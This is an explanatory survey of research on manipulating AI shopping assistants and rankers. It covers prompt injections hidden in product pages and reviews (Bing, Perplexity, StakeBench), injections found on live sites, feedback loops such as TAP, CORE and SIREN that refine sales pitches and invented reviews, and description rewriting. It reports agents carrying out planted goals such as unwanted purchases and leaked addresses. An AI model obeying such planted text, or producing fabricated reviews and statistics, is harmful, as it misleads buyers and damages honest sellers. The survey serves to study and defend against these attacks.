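A seller who doesn't have the model's weights can write a sentence telling the AI what to recommend, which is much simpler than optimizing a string. In early 2024, such a sentence made Bing's assistant recommend an invented camera about as often as real ones from well-known brands. Shopping agents built on 2025 models still carried out planted instructions in about half of laboratory trials. Security researchers have found such instructions on live commercial pages, but there is much less evidence that they work there.

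### How a description becomes a command

Developers train language models to follow instructions in ordinary language, so a model can mistake a request in the Elm's description for an instruction from the shop or the buyer. This is more likely if the planted text imitates the format around it. Some tests in Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr's *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) used punctuation that made the product data appear to end early, followed by a label that made the next sentence look like it came from the operator.

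A product page is a convenient place to put instructions to the AI. The seller writes the description and the shop passes it to the model when the model is choosing, so the seller doesn't have to break into any system. The page can also contain text that software reads but shoppers don't see, such as code comments, structured data for search engines, and text in the same color as the background. Because customers can post reviews, a rival can also plant instructions on a page it doesn't own.

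The planted text can promote the seller's own product or discredit someone else's. In traditional search, Nestaas and colleagues knew of no clear way for a page to lower a rival's ranking except by removing links to it. With a language model, the Elm's seller could write in its description that the Cedar is unsafe, and the model might then stop recommending the Cedar or repeat the accusation to the buyer.

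### Bing, Perplexity and plugins in early 2024

Nestaas and colleagues use the term "preference manipulation attack" for text that shifts a model's choice toward the attacker's product, whether or not it contains an explicit command. They reported their results to the affected companies in March 2024, so the findings apply to the assistants of that time.

The researchers put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their own website, then asked two live services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to find some of them and make a recommendation. Testing invented products doesn't distort anyone's real search results, but nobody would normally find these pages, so the researchers had to tell the search engine which site to look at.

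In one test with two invented cameras, Bing always recommended both when neither page contained planted instructions. When one page contained them, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since Bing had already been recommending both cameras every time, the instructions could only have produced this gap by making it recommend the other camera less often.

A second test added real cameras from brands such as Sony and Canon. Bing recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time, invented cameras without an injection 34.0%, and invented cameras with one 59.4%. The paper presents the last two figures as before and after the attack. But according to the appendix, both come from lists that mixed real cameras with invented ones, some injected and some not, and the rate for real cameras is the same in the before and after columns. The 34.0% therefore seems to be the rate for invented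 cameras that competed with injected ones in the same lists. If so, the injections may have lowered it, and a true before-and-after comparison could show a smaller gain.

In another test, the researchers added a footnote to their lab's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab. They then asked several assistants about the lab without naming a site. They ran ten trials with each model on Perplexity and counted only those in which the model read the page.

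| Assistant | Repeated the planted claim | Left out the lab's official site |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's default model | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Claude 3 Opus cited the official site in five trials, but in four of them it did so to warn that the site couldn't be trusted. Bing paraphrased the planted message in all five of its trials. These samples are small, but the results are nearly unanimous, and the assistants found the page through an ordinary search.

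Plugins are outside tools that a chatbot can call, and the model chooses among them by reading their makers' descriptions, much as it reads product listings. Nestaas and colleagues offered Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo several news plugins. The models were up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a plugin with a manipulated description as to choose its competitors, and in some cases the manipulation raised the plugin's share from 0% to over 90%.

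A plugin description that accused the other plugins' makers of serious crimes worked, while one that only called the plugin the best source of news did not. The researchers conclude that exaggerated claims can succeed without an explicit command, but the example they print also tells the model which plugin to use, so it doesn't show whether the claims would have worked alone.

When the planted text repeated the words of the user's request, Bing named only the attacker's camera in 36% of answers, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. Planted text could also promote a product on a different page, though with Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with at least 95% for text on the product's own page. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer never mentioned the page with the planted text, which would let a seller deny involvement.

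The advantage shrank when several pages contained injected instructions, and could turn into a loss for everyone. Microsoft has since changed Bing in response to the findings, so nobody can repeat the experiments exactly.

### Shopping agents and who bears the harm

Unlike an assistant that only recommends products, a shopping agent can spend money before anyone checks its choice. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) introduced StakeBench, a set of 264 attacks on shopping agents, sorted by whether the direct victim is the user, a seller or the platform. The agents work in a mock online store, where the attacker can write only reviews, star ratings and product details, as a reviewer or seller could.

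The researchers tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran every attack three times on each of the four combinations, for a total of 3,168 runs. The table covers only the attacks planted in the store's content (468 runs per row), not those in which the attacker could alter the user's request.

| Agent | Model | Agent carried out the planted goal | User's own task went wrong |
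|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 45.3% |

Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the success rate by 27 points with NanoBrowser and by less than 1 point with BrowserUse. Testing a language model alone is therefore a poor guide to how a complete shopping agent will behave.

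Attacks on sellers, such as turning the agent against a product or getting it to cancel an order, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs, depending on the agent, and disrupted the user's task in more than a third. Attacks on users, such as unwanted purchases and leaked addresses, succeeded about half the time but disrupted the task in only 19% of runs. A buyer who asked for a coffee machine and received one might never suspect that planted text had determined which one the agent bought.

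The three categories overlap. If the Elm's seller tricks an agent into buying the Elm, StakeBench counts this as harm to the user, but the maker of the Cedar may also lose a sale. The figures for harm to the platform aren't independent either, because StakeBench labels every planted attack on a user or seller as also harming the platform.

Attacks were most successful when the planted goal resembled what the user wanted:

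| Planted goal | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a different product of the kind the user asked for | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Buy a product from another category | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.6% | 27.8% |

Agents most readily accept instructions that make a small change to the user's request. This is bad for honest sellers of coffee machines, because a small change is all a dishonest seller wants. An agent told to buy the Elm is still doing what the user asked, except for which machine it buys.

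Other information on the page sometimes protected the agent. When a hostile review was written to get an order cancelled, GPT-5 complied in 56% of runs if the review's star rating was also bad, but in only 19% if the rating was good. Gemini complied in 86% of runs with either rating. A good rating is weak protection because whoever writes the review also picks the rating.

StakeBench's success rates come from carefully prepared attacks. The researchers wrote a much larger pool of planted texts, tried them on other models, and kept those that were realistic, distinct and easy to score. A typical seller's first attempt might do worse. Both models tested in the benchmark date from 2025, and it doesn't test added defenses.

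### Letting the assistant make the sales pitch

The Elm's seller doesn't know what a particular buyer cares about, but the buyer's assistant may know that the buyer has a small kitchen and likes milky coffee. In October 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a provider of a product or service could use that knowledge without seeing it, in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*

Their planted text, which contains no private information, steers the assistant in three ways:

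1. Keep the provider's product at the center of the comparison.
2. Connect the product's real features to what the assistant knows about the user.
3. Offer help with the next step, such as preparing a setup checklist.

GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six other models or copies of models played the users. Each simulated user had a task, some preferences and three candidate products, and could approve or reject the assistant's proposal. The researchers ran 144 episodes per condition for each simulated user in three existing test environments for personal assistants. The table shows how often users approved the provider's product, averaged over the six models.

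| Environment | Neutral product text | All three instructions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Much of PARE's effect came from the personal connection, which gave the user a reason to want the product. Without such a reason, repeated offers of help weren't persuasive. When GPT-5 also played the user, keeping the product in focus raised approval from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding the personal connection raised it to 79.9%, while adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34.0%.

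The 77-point gain probably overstates the danger for assistants that already personalize their advice. In PARE, the assistant almost never linked the target product to the user's private notes unless the planted text told it to, so the experiment compared a personal pitch with a generic one. In ProPerSim, where the assistant receives relevant memories automatically, the personal connection added only 4.9 points.

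The researchers tested the attack only on products that met the user's core requirements, and the simulated user approved these less often when they were worse than their rivals in quality and cost. When the researchers replayed proposals that matched the product to the wrong requirements, the simulated user rejected all of them, however long and detailed. Real buyers may be more or less skeptical than language models playing buyers.

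### What researchers have found on real pages

Finding an instruction on a page shows that somebody tried to influence an AI. It doesn't show that any AI obeyed.

The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 snapshot of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news stories. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

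Only 1,040 of these promoted content or products, and they came from 35 hosts (roughly, websites). Another 502, on 85 hosts, were demands for positive reviews. Many of the rest were meant to disrupt or deter programs that copy web pages, for instance by asking for random numbers. The true total is higher, because the search would miss instructions in other languages and polite suggestions that avoid the usual phrases.

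About 87% of the injections were invisible to visitors. Among the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes several individual cases:

- A page for a spa in Costa Rica had hidden text asking AI systems to write only praise and to compare it favorably with competitors.
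- A site impersonating a betting company used a visible line in its footer to present itself as the only trustworthy source.
- A page selling running shoes had off-screen text ordering an agent to buy them. The text refers to a test, so the page may have been somebody's demonstration.
- A scam advertisement for "military" glasses contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it.

Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an ad-review system in actual use.

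Established companies have tried a related method. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button sends the user's assistant a ready-made prompt meant to make it remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first in later conversations. The prompt is in the button's link, so a shop couldn't stop it by cleaning up its product descriptions.

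Google's researchers also scanned public web pages. SecurityWeek reported that they found injections meant for search engine optimization, as well as pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away and some malicious attacks.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether injections from real pages work. They asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections, each in four formats, and the models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. This rate is a poor estimate for shopping because most of the injections weren't advertisements, and a command to print random numbers, for example, has nothing to do with summarizing a page. The StakeBench results suggest that an agent already shopping for a coffee machine would follow "buy this coffee machine" more often.

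The trade publication Search Engine World ran a test that was closer to a purchase. Its *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports that one of twelve assistants obeyed a hidden line of text and three warned the user about it.

### Where the technique fails

Developers now train models to give the operator's and user's instructions priority over commands in the material they read. This training helps against crude commands. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, closed models such as GPT followed 0.6% of the injections and pointed out 25% of them. But in StakeBench, where the planted text suited the task and the model could act on it, GPT-5 carried out 42% to 53% of the planted goals. A model can also identify an injection and still follow it, as happened in six runs.

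Hidden text also fails if the shop removes it before the model reads the page. But software that only strips out a page's formatting can help the hidden text work, because it keeps the text and discards the evidence that it was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed 3.9% of injections when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's code. Part of the difference arose because models failed to produce any answer in 20% of runs with the longer code, compared with less than 1% with plain text. About half of the injections in their collection were in technical headers that accompany a page, so an assistant given only the page's text would not receive them.

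Removing all hidden text still leaves visible descriptions, reviews and pictures. In a small StakeBench experiment, the researchers added false promotional cues to the photo of a 15-pack of soda and left the page's text unchanged. The agents chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, they chose it 23% of the time.

An instruction has no effect if the model never reads it. In the GitHub test, models on Perplexity failed to read the page in two or three of every ten trials, even though the page ranked among the top five ordinary search results for the lab. In one set of StakeBench purchases, BrowserUse carried out the planted goal in 71% of runs when it started from the store's homepage and in 97% when it started at the planted text. Most of the failures from the homepage therefore seem to have happened before the agent reached the instruction,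 so agents that navigate more reliably may be easier to attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. One campaign was a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service.

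## Arguments and reviews refined by querying the model

A seller who can query a ranker does not need its weights. The seller can have a language model draft a sales pitch and revise it based on the resulting rank. Success rates vary widely between experiments.

### How the loop works

For the Elm coffee machine, the loop would go like this:

1. A drafting model receives the buyer's request and the product data, and writes a passage in favor of the Elm.
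2. The seller adds the passage to the Elm's listing, and the ranker ranks all the machines.
3. The drafting model receives its old passage and the new ranking, and writes a revision.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the Elm reaches the desired rank or the budget of tries runs out.

A ranking gives much less information than a gradient. But the drafting model can already write sales arguments, so it has far fewer options to search. In some versions, it also receives the ranker's written answer. If the ranker put the Alder first for its low price, the drafting model could write in its next draft that the Elm costs less per cup.

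A single line of drafts can get stuck on a bad idea, so Pfrommer and colleagues used a tree search that develops several drafts at once. They adapted it from Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which other researchers had designed to get forbidden answers out of chatbots. In each round, the drafting model writes several revisions of each remaining draft. The ranker answers twice for each revision, and the search keeps the revisions with the best average score. The search stops when a draft averages more than 7 on the researchers' 8-point scale, which means the product must come first in at least one of the two answers and no lower than second in the other.

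Nimase and colleagues compared this search with asking a model for a single passage without consulting the ranker. The table shows the normalized rank gain with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker.

| Drafting model | One draft, no feedback | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.017 | – |
| 8 billion weights | 0.053 | 0.179 |
| 14 billion weights | 0.051 | 0.177 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.042 | – |

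The smallest model wrote weaker pitches, but increasing model size beyond 8 billion parameters didn't help. Access to the ranker more than tripled the gain, giving TAP the highest average of the 15 methods compared. TAP moved 24% of targets into first place, compared with 7% for the single draft.

Revision may not explain all of the improvement. The search used an average of 74 ranker answers per target, so it could try many drafts and keep the best. It also tested them under the same prompt that the researchers later used for scoring, an advantage the single draft did not have. A fairer test of revision would have a model write dozens of drafts without feedback and then use the ranker to choose the best one.

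### Real product pages and a live search engine

Pfrommer and colleagues were the first to use such a loop to promote products. They collected 1,147 pages from manufacturers' websites, covering 50 categories of goods such as electronics, appliances and garden equipment. Their experiments used eight products per category, each from a different brand.

Before trying any attacks, the researchers measured how much a product's name, its page and its position in the prompt affected its ranking. A famous brand may also have a better page, so to separate the two effects they had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page to describe each of the rival products, keeping the original structure. They then ranked 80 random pairings of names and pages in each category.

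The experiment compared the three factors using the F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. A value of about 1 means the factor makes no real difference. Product names had a strong effect on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, while the pages had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo. All the models favored products that came early in the prompt, and the median F-statistic for position was about 127 for Mixtral 8x22B.

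The balance varied by category. When GPT-4 Turbo ranked tablets, Samsung's did well with every page except the one written for CHUWI, a lesser-known brand. That page ranked poorly under almost any name.

The researchers then took the lowest-ranked product in each category and used the tree search to write a passage for the top of its page.

| Ranker | Average gain in points | Share of the gap to first place closed |
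|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.0 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.0 | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.1 | 76% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.9 | 54% |

GPT-4 Turbo was surprisingly easy to influence, given that ordinary page content had barely affected its rankings. Pfrommer and colleagues suspect this is because the model was trained to follow instructions. Their search could produce commands as well as arguments, so the results don't show what argument alone can do.

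The last row comes from Sonar Large Online, a live service from the search company Perplexity whose model could read web pages. The researchers put altered copies of the product pages on their own server, at randomly named addresses so that the names wouldn't affect the ranking. They reused the passages written for GPT-4 Turbo, repeating each one 15 times across the page in case Sonar read only part of it.

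The products rose by almost three places on average, even though the search that produced the altered text had never queried Sonar. However, the researchers gave Sonar the links, so the altered pages didn't have to compete for a place in the search results. The researchers could test Perplexity's full search tool only informally, but it seemed to have the same weakness.

### Reasoning and reviews for Amazon products

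CORE, the method from Jin and colleagues, repeatedly revises a single draft and specifies its style. In the reasoning style, the drafting model compares the target with its rivals step by step and concludes that the target is best. In the review style, it makes the same case in the voice of a customer who has bought the product and tried the alternatives. A second model, the optimizer, compares the current ranking with the desired one and revises the draft. This repeats until the two rankings are similar enough or the budget runs out.

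The researchers tested CORE on ProductBench, their collection of Amazon search results for 200 products in each of 15 categories. Each search supplied up to ten candidates, with the target always last. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 ranked the products, and each model also wrote and revised the drafts meant to influence its own ranking. Using whichever style worked better in each case, CORE raised the average share of targets in first place from zero to 80.3%, and in the top three from zero to 86.6%.

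Jin and colleagues explain the starting rate of zero with a simple model of position bias:

log P(first) = f − λk + c

Here P(first) is the probability that the product ranks first, f measures the appeal of its text, k is the product's position in the prompt, λ is the strength of the position bias, and c is a constant. With the paper's illustrative value of λ = 0.3, moving a product from first to tenth in the prompt multiplies its chance of ranking first by e^−2.7, or about 1/15. CORE's text has to raise f enough to cancel this penalty.

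The two styles performed about equally well in the Home & Kitchen category, which had 200 targets:

| Ranker | First place with reasoning | First place with a review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude 4 | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Grok-3 | 77.0% | 78.5% |

With 200 targets, each of these rates has a standard error of almost 3 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Gemini's preference for reviews is more credible because it also appears in other categories.

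The choice of drafting model mattered only a little here too. With the reasoning style and GPT-4o as the ranker, replacing GPT-4o as the drafter lowered the first-place rate from 81% to 76–79.5%. Replacing it as the optimizer lowered the rate to 74–77%.

Jin and colleagues also report that CORE easily beats TAP, whose texts put only 34% of Home & Kitchen targets first with GPT-4o. But they wrote the TAP texts with Llama-3.1-8B and then tested them on GPT-4o, whereas CORE queried GPT-4o throughout. This gave CORE an advantage, so the comparison doesn't show that CORE is the better search method.

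### Why a rerun found smaller effects

Yu and colleagues reran CORE's code on 576 queries, using GPT-4o mini to draft and optimize the text and to rank the products. Three of the four researchers had also worked on CORE, so this wasn't an independent replication. The share of targets in the top three rose from 16.5% to 47.0% with reasoning and to 66.7% with a review. The target came first in 32.8% of queries with reasoning and 55.6% with a review.

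The web pages mixed in with the Amazon products explain little of the gap between the two studies. The web targets had less room to rise because they were already in the top three 63.5% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the Amazon targets. But across both styles, 437 of about 892 attempts (49%) on Amazon products that started outside the top three moved the product into it, and including the web pages gives almost the same rate.

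The ranker is a more plausible explanation. Nimase and colleagues found GPT-4o mini the hardest to influence of the four language models they tested as rankers. GPT-4o mini also wrote and revised the texts in the rerun, possibly less well than CORE's larger models did. The limit of five rounds may have mattered too.

Even the starting rates differ. Jin and colleagues report that no unaltered target reached the top three in any category with any of the four rankers, but 7.1% did in the rerun, which used six of the same Amazon categories. GPT-4o mini may follow the original order less closely. Separating these explanations would require running GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the same queries with the same budget.

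The rerun also shows how much the effect of these texts depends on their length. The median altered text had 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest ones. When the researchers cut the added passages until the whole text was no longer than an honest description, the share of targets in the top three fell from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. A shop with a strict character limit might therefore make the method less effective, although a loop that searched for short passages from the start could do better than cutting long ones afterwards.

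### What more tries can find

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 20 tries and recorded when each success came. They used queries for restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours instead of products, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as the rankers.

The researchers saved the web pages that each model found for a query, then edited their copy of one page that mentioned the target business. On every try, the model received the same pages in the same order, so only the edited text differed. They also ran 160 trials with the unedited pages, and the target never came first.

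Each trial used one of 23 techniques, which differed in where the text went and whether it made a claim or gave an instruction. The target reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. The last two columns cover only the 92 trials in which the researchers tested the full set of techniques.

| Tries allowed | All trials | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 13.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 32.3% | 39.1% | 4.3% |
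| 10 | 41.1% | 47.8% | 17.4% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 60.9% | 26.1% |

The overall success rate of 50% is somewhat inflated because 32 of the 124 trials used eight techniques that had mostly worked before. Those trials, run on new queries, succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the 92 trials that used the full set of techniques. All 124 trials also came from only eight combinations of query and model, with success rates from 26% to 100%, so the average for other queries could be quite different.

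The rates rise steeply with more tries, but they would rise even if the drafting model learned nothing from its failures. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 independent attempts had a 9.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The actual rate was lower, presumably because some combinations of page, query and technique were much harder than others. Caville and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of trying again.

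The example of a wildlife tour suggests how feedback might help. Sonnet 5 initially left the tour out of its top three, citing the rivals' ratings and review counts. General praise earned the tour only an honorable mention. On the seventh try, the drafting model imitated the rivals' evidence with specific, invented statistics, and the tour rose to second. Repeating the claim across the page dropped the tour from the top three again, but a more restrained version put it first on the ninth try. Sonnet attributed the claims to the business's own marketing when it ranked the tour second, but presented an invented statistic as fact when it ranked the tour first.

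Because the loop stopped at its first success, which could have been luck, the researchers ran each of the 62 winning texts in ten fresh sessions. The target came first in 94% of the sessions with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet. In 26% of the Sonnet sessions, it wasn't ranked.

Claims worked better than commands. When the text was in the visible part of the page, claims produced an average rank gain of 0.96 and commands 0.21, counting the best rank reached in each trial. Sonnet sometimes recognized a command as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from. It had more trouble with false claims, which can look just like ordinary web page content.

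### Invented customers and invented evidence

CORE's review style is dishonest by design, because it tells the drafting model to write as if it had bought the product and compared it with others. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a car-engine hose rose from tenth place to first with a review written by a language model. The review described invented tests of several hoses, in which a named rival failed under pressure and high heat.

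Calling this mere optimization would be misleading, because the added text can be false. Adding the Elm's real brewing time gives the ranker better information about that machine, but adding a fictitious customer who tried the Cedar and found it unreliable gives the ranker false information about both machines. The false review can also mislead shoppers who read the listing. Jin and colleagues showed samples to 20 people, who judged 18% of the reviews and 12% of the unaltered texts to be manipulated.

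The reasoning style doesn't require an invented customer, but the loop favors text that improves the product's rank, whether or not the text is true. If a false specification moves the Elm up and an accurate one doesn't, the loop keeps the false one. Caville and colleagues also allowed false claims and say that a test limited to truthful text is still needed. CORE's results can't substitute for one, so it remains unclear how much an honest seller could improve a product's rank by the same method.

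## Rewriting the description without addressing the model

A seller can also have a language model rewrite a description once, without adding instructions for the ranker or checking the product's resulting rank. In tests on real product listings, such rewrites usually moved a product by less than one place on average, though a few products gained much more. Some rewriting styles reliably moved products down.

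### Better wording and invented facts

A rewrite can add a true fact, such as the Elm's real heating time, add an invented one, or change only the tone. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a rewrite calls a product "unequivocally" compatible, which makes the claim sound more certain but adds no information.

Rewriting instructions often call for information the description doesn't contain. A model told to add statistics to a description that has none, with no other source to draw on, can only leave the text alone or make some up. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, applied published rewriting methods to 80 fictional products, then used a classifier to check the numbers in each new description against the product's specifications. The classifier flagged all 80 descriptions written with a widely used instruction for adding statistics. That instruction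 calls for compelling figures and allows hypothetical data, and one rewrite included an invented "18% improvement in heat retention". In a sample of 50 rewrites, the majority vote of three human reviewers matched the classifier's verdicts.

Other instructions, taken from E-GEO and C-SEO Bench, two benchmarks for this kind of rewriting, rarely led to invented numbers. The classifier flagged two of the 80 descriptions written with the E-GEO instruction and none of those written with the C-SEO Bench instruction. But it checked only numbers. The C-SEO Bench instruction tells the model to preserve the core content, but also to make the reader believe the text is more valuable than other sources. A model can follow that instruction by overselling the Elm without inventing any numbers.

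Yu and colleagues classified each method before computing any results. They counted five as fabricating or inflating: an authoritative tone, added quotations, added citations, added statistics and repeated keywords. They counted four as legitimate changes of style: smoother prose, simpler language, technical terms and unusual words. This division describes what a language model does with the instructions better than it describes the edits themselves. A seller who quotes a real magazine review isn't fabricating anything, but a model given only the product description has no review to quote.

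### What the original 40% measured

The nine methods come from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term generative engine optimization. It covered web pages in general, and only about a tenth of its queries came from people who wanted to buy or do something. For each query, the researchers fetched the top five Google results, rewrote one chosen at random, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer that cited its sources.

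Their main measure was how much of the answer drew on the rewritten page:

visibility = Σ (words in sentence s × e^(−pos(s)/n)) / (words in the whole answer)

The sum covers the sentences that cite the page, pos(s) is a sentence's position, and n is the number of sentences. The exponential gives earlier sentences more weight. Adding quotations raised the average score from 19.3 to 27.2, a 41% increase, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Repeating keywords from the query, an old search engine optimization technique, lowered the average score to 17.7.

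A page can gain a lot on this measure without moving up in rank. Suppose an answer has ten sentences of equal length, and only the third cites the Elm's page. If a rewrite leads the model to cite the page in the fourth sentence too, the visibility score rises by about 90%, but the Elm is still the third product mentioned. So the gain of up to about 40% doesn't mean that the product ranks higher or that the model would recommend it to 40% more shoppers.

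The study also did not keep changes in wording separate from changes in facts. One example adds "a staggering 70% increase" in the involvement of robots to a page about automation, with no source in the printed text. Aggarwal and colleagues nonetheless describe their examples as adding no substantial new information.

*Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) measured how rewritten descriptions affected products' ranks in conventional recommender systems that convert descriptions into numerical features. The rewrites raised the target products' ranks, and human evaluators found the text realistic. However, the researchers used a ranking objective to train the model that wrote the descriptions, so the results don't show what ordinary copywriting would achieve.

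### E-GEO's shopping requests

The largest test of rewriting on product lists is Bagga, Farias and colleagues' *E-GEO* (2025), which has since been substantially revised. It contains 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods. Language models selected posts whose writers wanted to buy something and lightly edited them to sound like messages to a shopping assistant. The requests average 59 words and often include a budget, past disappointments and preferred brands.

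The researchers paired each request with ten Amazon listings. Search software picked the 30 closest matches from a catalogue of about 17 million products, and a language model chose ten of them. Human reviewers judged about nine of the ten to be relevant, so the target product usually faced real competitors.

For the main tests, the researchers used 2,000 requests and chose one listing at random for each. A language model rewrote that listing without seeing the request, because a seller can't know what future buyers will ask. Five other models then ranked the ten products with the old text and with the new text. The score is the number of places the listing gained, which can average at most 4.5 when the targets are chosen at random.

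The first test imitated a seller with little time. Seven models received a single sentence asking them to optimize the description so that a language model would rank it higher.

| Model that rewrote the listing | Average places gained | Lowest average with one ranker | Highest average with one ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.57 | −0.20 | +1.12 |
| GPT-5 | +0.56 | +0.13 | +0.87 |
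| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.36 | +0.15 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +0.26 | −0.26 | +1.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.16 | −0.09 | +0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.03 | −0.27 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.36 | −0.49 | −0.07 |

Even the best result, 0.57 places, is a normalized rank gain of only about 0.06. GPT-4o mini's rewrites lowered listings' ranks with every ranker. Longer descriptions gained no more than shorter ones, and bulleted lists explained little of the difference, so the better models' gains didn't come just from adding text or structure.

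### Which instructions worked

Bagga and colleagues then wrote fifteen more specific instructions and gave them to GPT-4.1. Only four did better on average than the one-sentence request. These were to imitate the format of a chatbot's answer, add a list of frequently asked questions, highlight the product's advantages, and use headings and bullets. Rewriting the description in an advertising style moved the average product down 1.8 places. Rewriting it as a short story, which was included as a deliberately bad idea, moved the average product down 4.4 places.

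Next, the researchers had a language model improve each instruction:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrites a batch of 100 listings using the current instruction.
2. Four rankers score the results.
3. Another copy of GPT-4.1 reads the scores from all the rounds so far and proposes a new instruction, aiming to help with the worst-performing ranker without hurting the best.
4. After 20 batches, the researchers keep the instruction that scored best on a separate set of requests.

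The procedure uses feedback from rankers only to find a general instruction. A seller could then apply that instruction to the Elm without querying the shop's model. The table shows the average places gained with all five test rankers for nine of the fifteen instructions.

| Starting instruction | Before optimization | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Use rare vocabulary | −0.27 | +0.29 |
| Highlight unique advantages | +0.03 | +0.26 |
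| Write like an advertisement | −1.82 | +0.20 |
| Add frequently asked questions | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Format like a chatbot's answer | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| Sound authoritative | −0.64 | +0.12 |
| Improve the flow | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| Write a short story | −4.36 | −0.25 |
| Reduce to one sentence | −1.49 | −0.42 |

Optimization improved most of the fifteen instructions, but much of the improvement came from repairing bad ones, and six still lowered the average product's rank. The best optimized instruction raised GPT-4.1's average gain to 0.29 places, about half of what GPT-5 and Claude achieved with the one-sentence request. Choosing a better writing model would probably help the Elm's seller more than refining the instruction.

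The optimized instructions converged on a common style. At the start, the fifteen had almost nothing in common except a requirement to preserve the facts. By the end, most called for text that was easy to scan, rich in relevant keywords and matched to buyers' likely questions, and they still required the facts to be preserved. The researchers scored these features by hand. A numerical comparison also showed that the instructions had become more similar in meaning.

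The common style transferred unevenly, though they call it transferable. GPT-5 and Claude served only as test rankers and had no role in the optimization. With both models, most of the instructions did better than their starting points. But with GPT-5, only four of the fifteen did better than leaving the listing alone, and the largest gain was 0.11 places, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

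The model didn't always preserve the facts when told to. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites made with the optimized version of the authoritative instruction against the original listings. They gave an average score of 91 out of 100 for faithfulness and no score below 77. That is fairly good, but the inaccuracies could still involve a claim that matters to a buyer.

### Fourteen dishonest rewrites

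Bagga and colleagues also wrote fourteen adversarial instructions for GPT-4.1. Some were to insert commands or hidden text, and others were to add fabricated reviews, awards or statistics, extreme superlatives, hints that rivals disappoint, or false urgency. They tested each on 200 listings with the same five rankers.

The ranking prompt included instructions to mark down manipulative descriptions and list any that looked questionable. Across the 70 combinations of instruction and ranker, rewrites that were flagged more often tended to rank lower. With GPT-5 as the ranker, rewrites using superlatives lowered the average product by 4.1 places. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, while some attacks did better with DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini.

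This pattern is partly built into the test, because the same prompt asked the rankers to flag and penalize manipulation. The result shows that rankers can act on such a warning, but they might not penalize superlatives in a shop whose prompt doesn't include one. The warning may also be part of why the honest advertising style did poorly.

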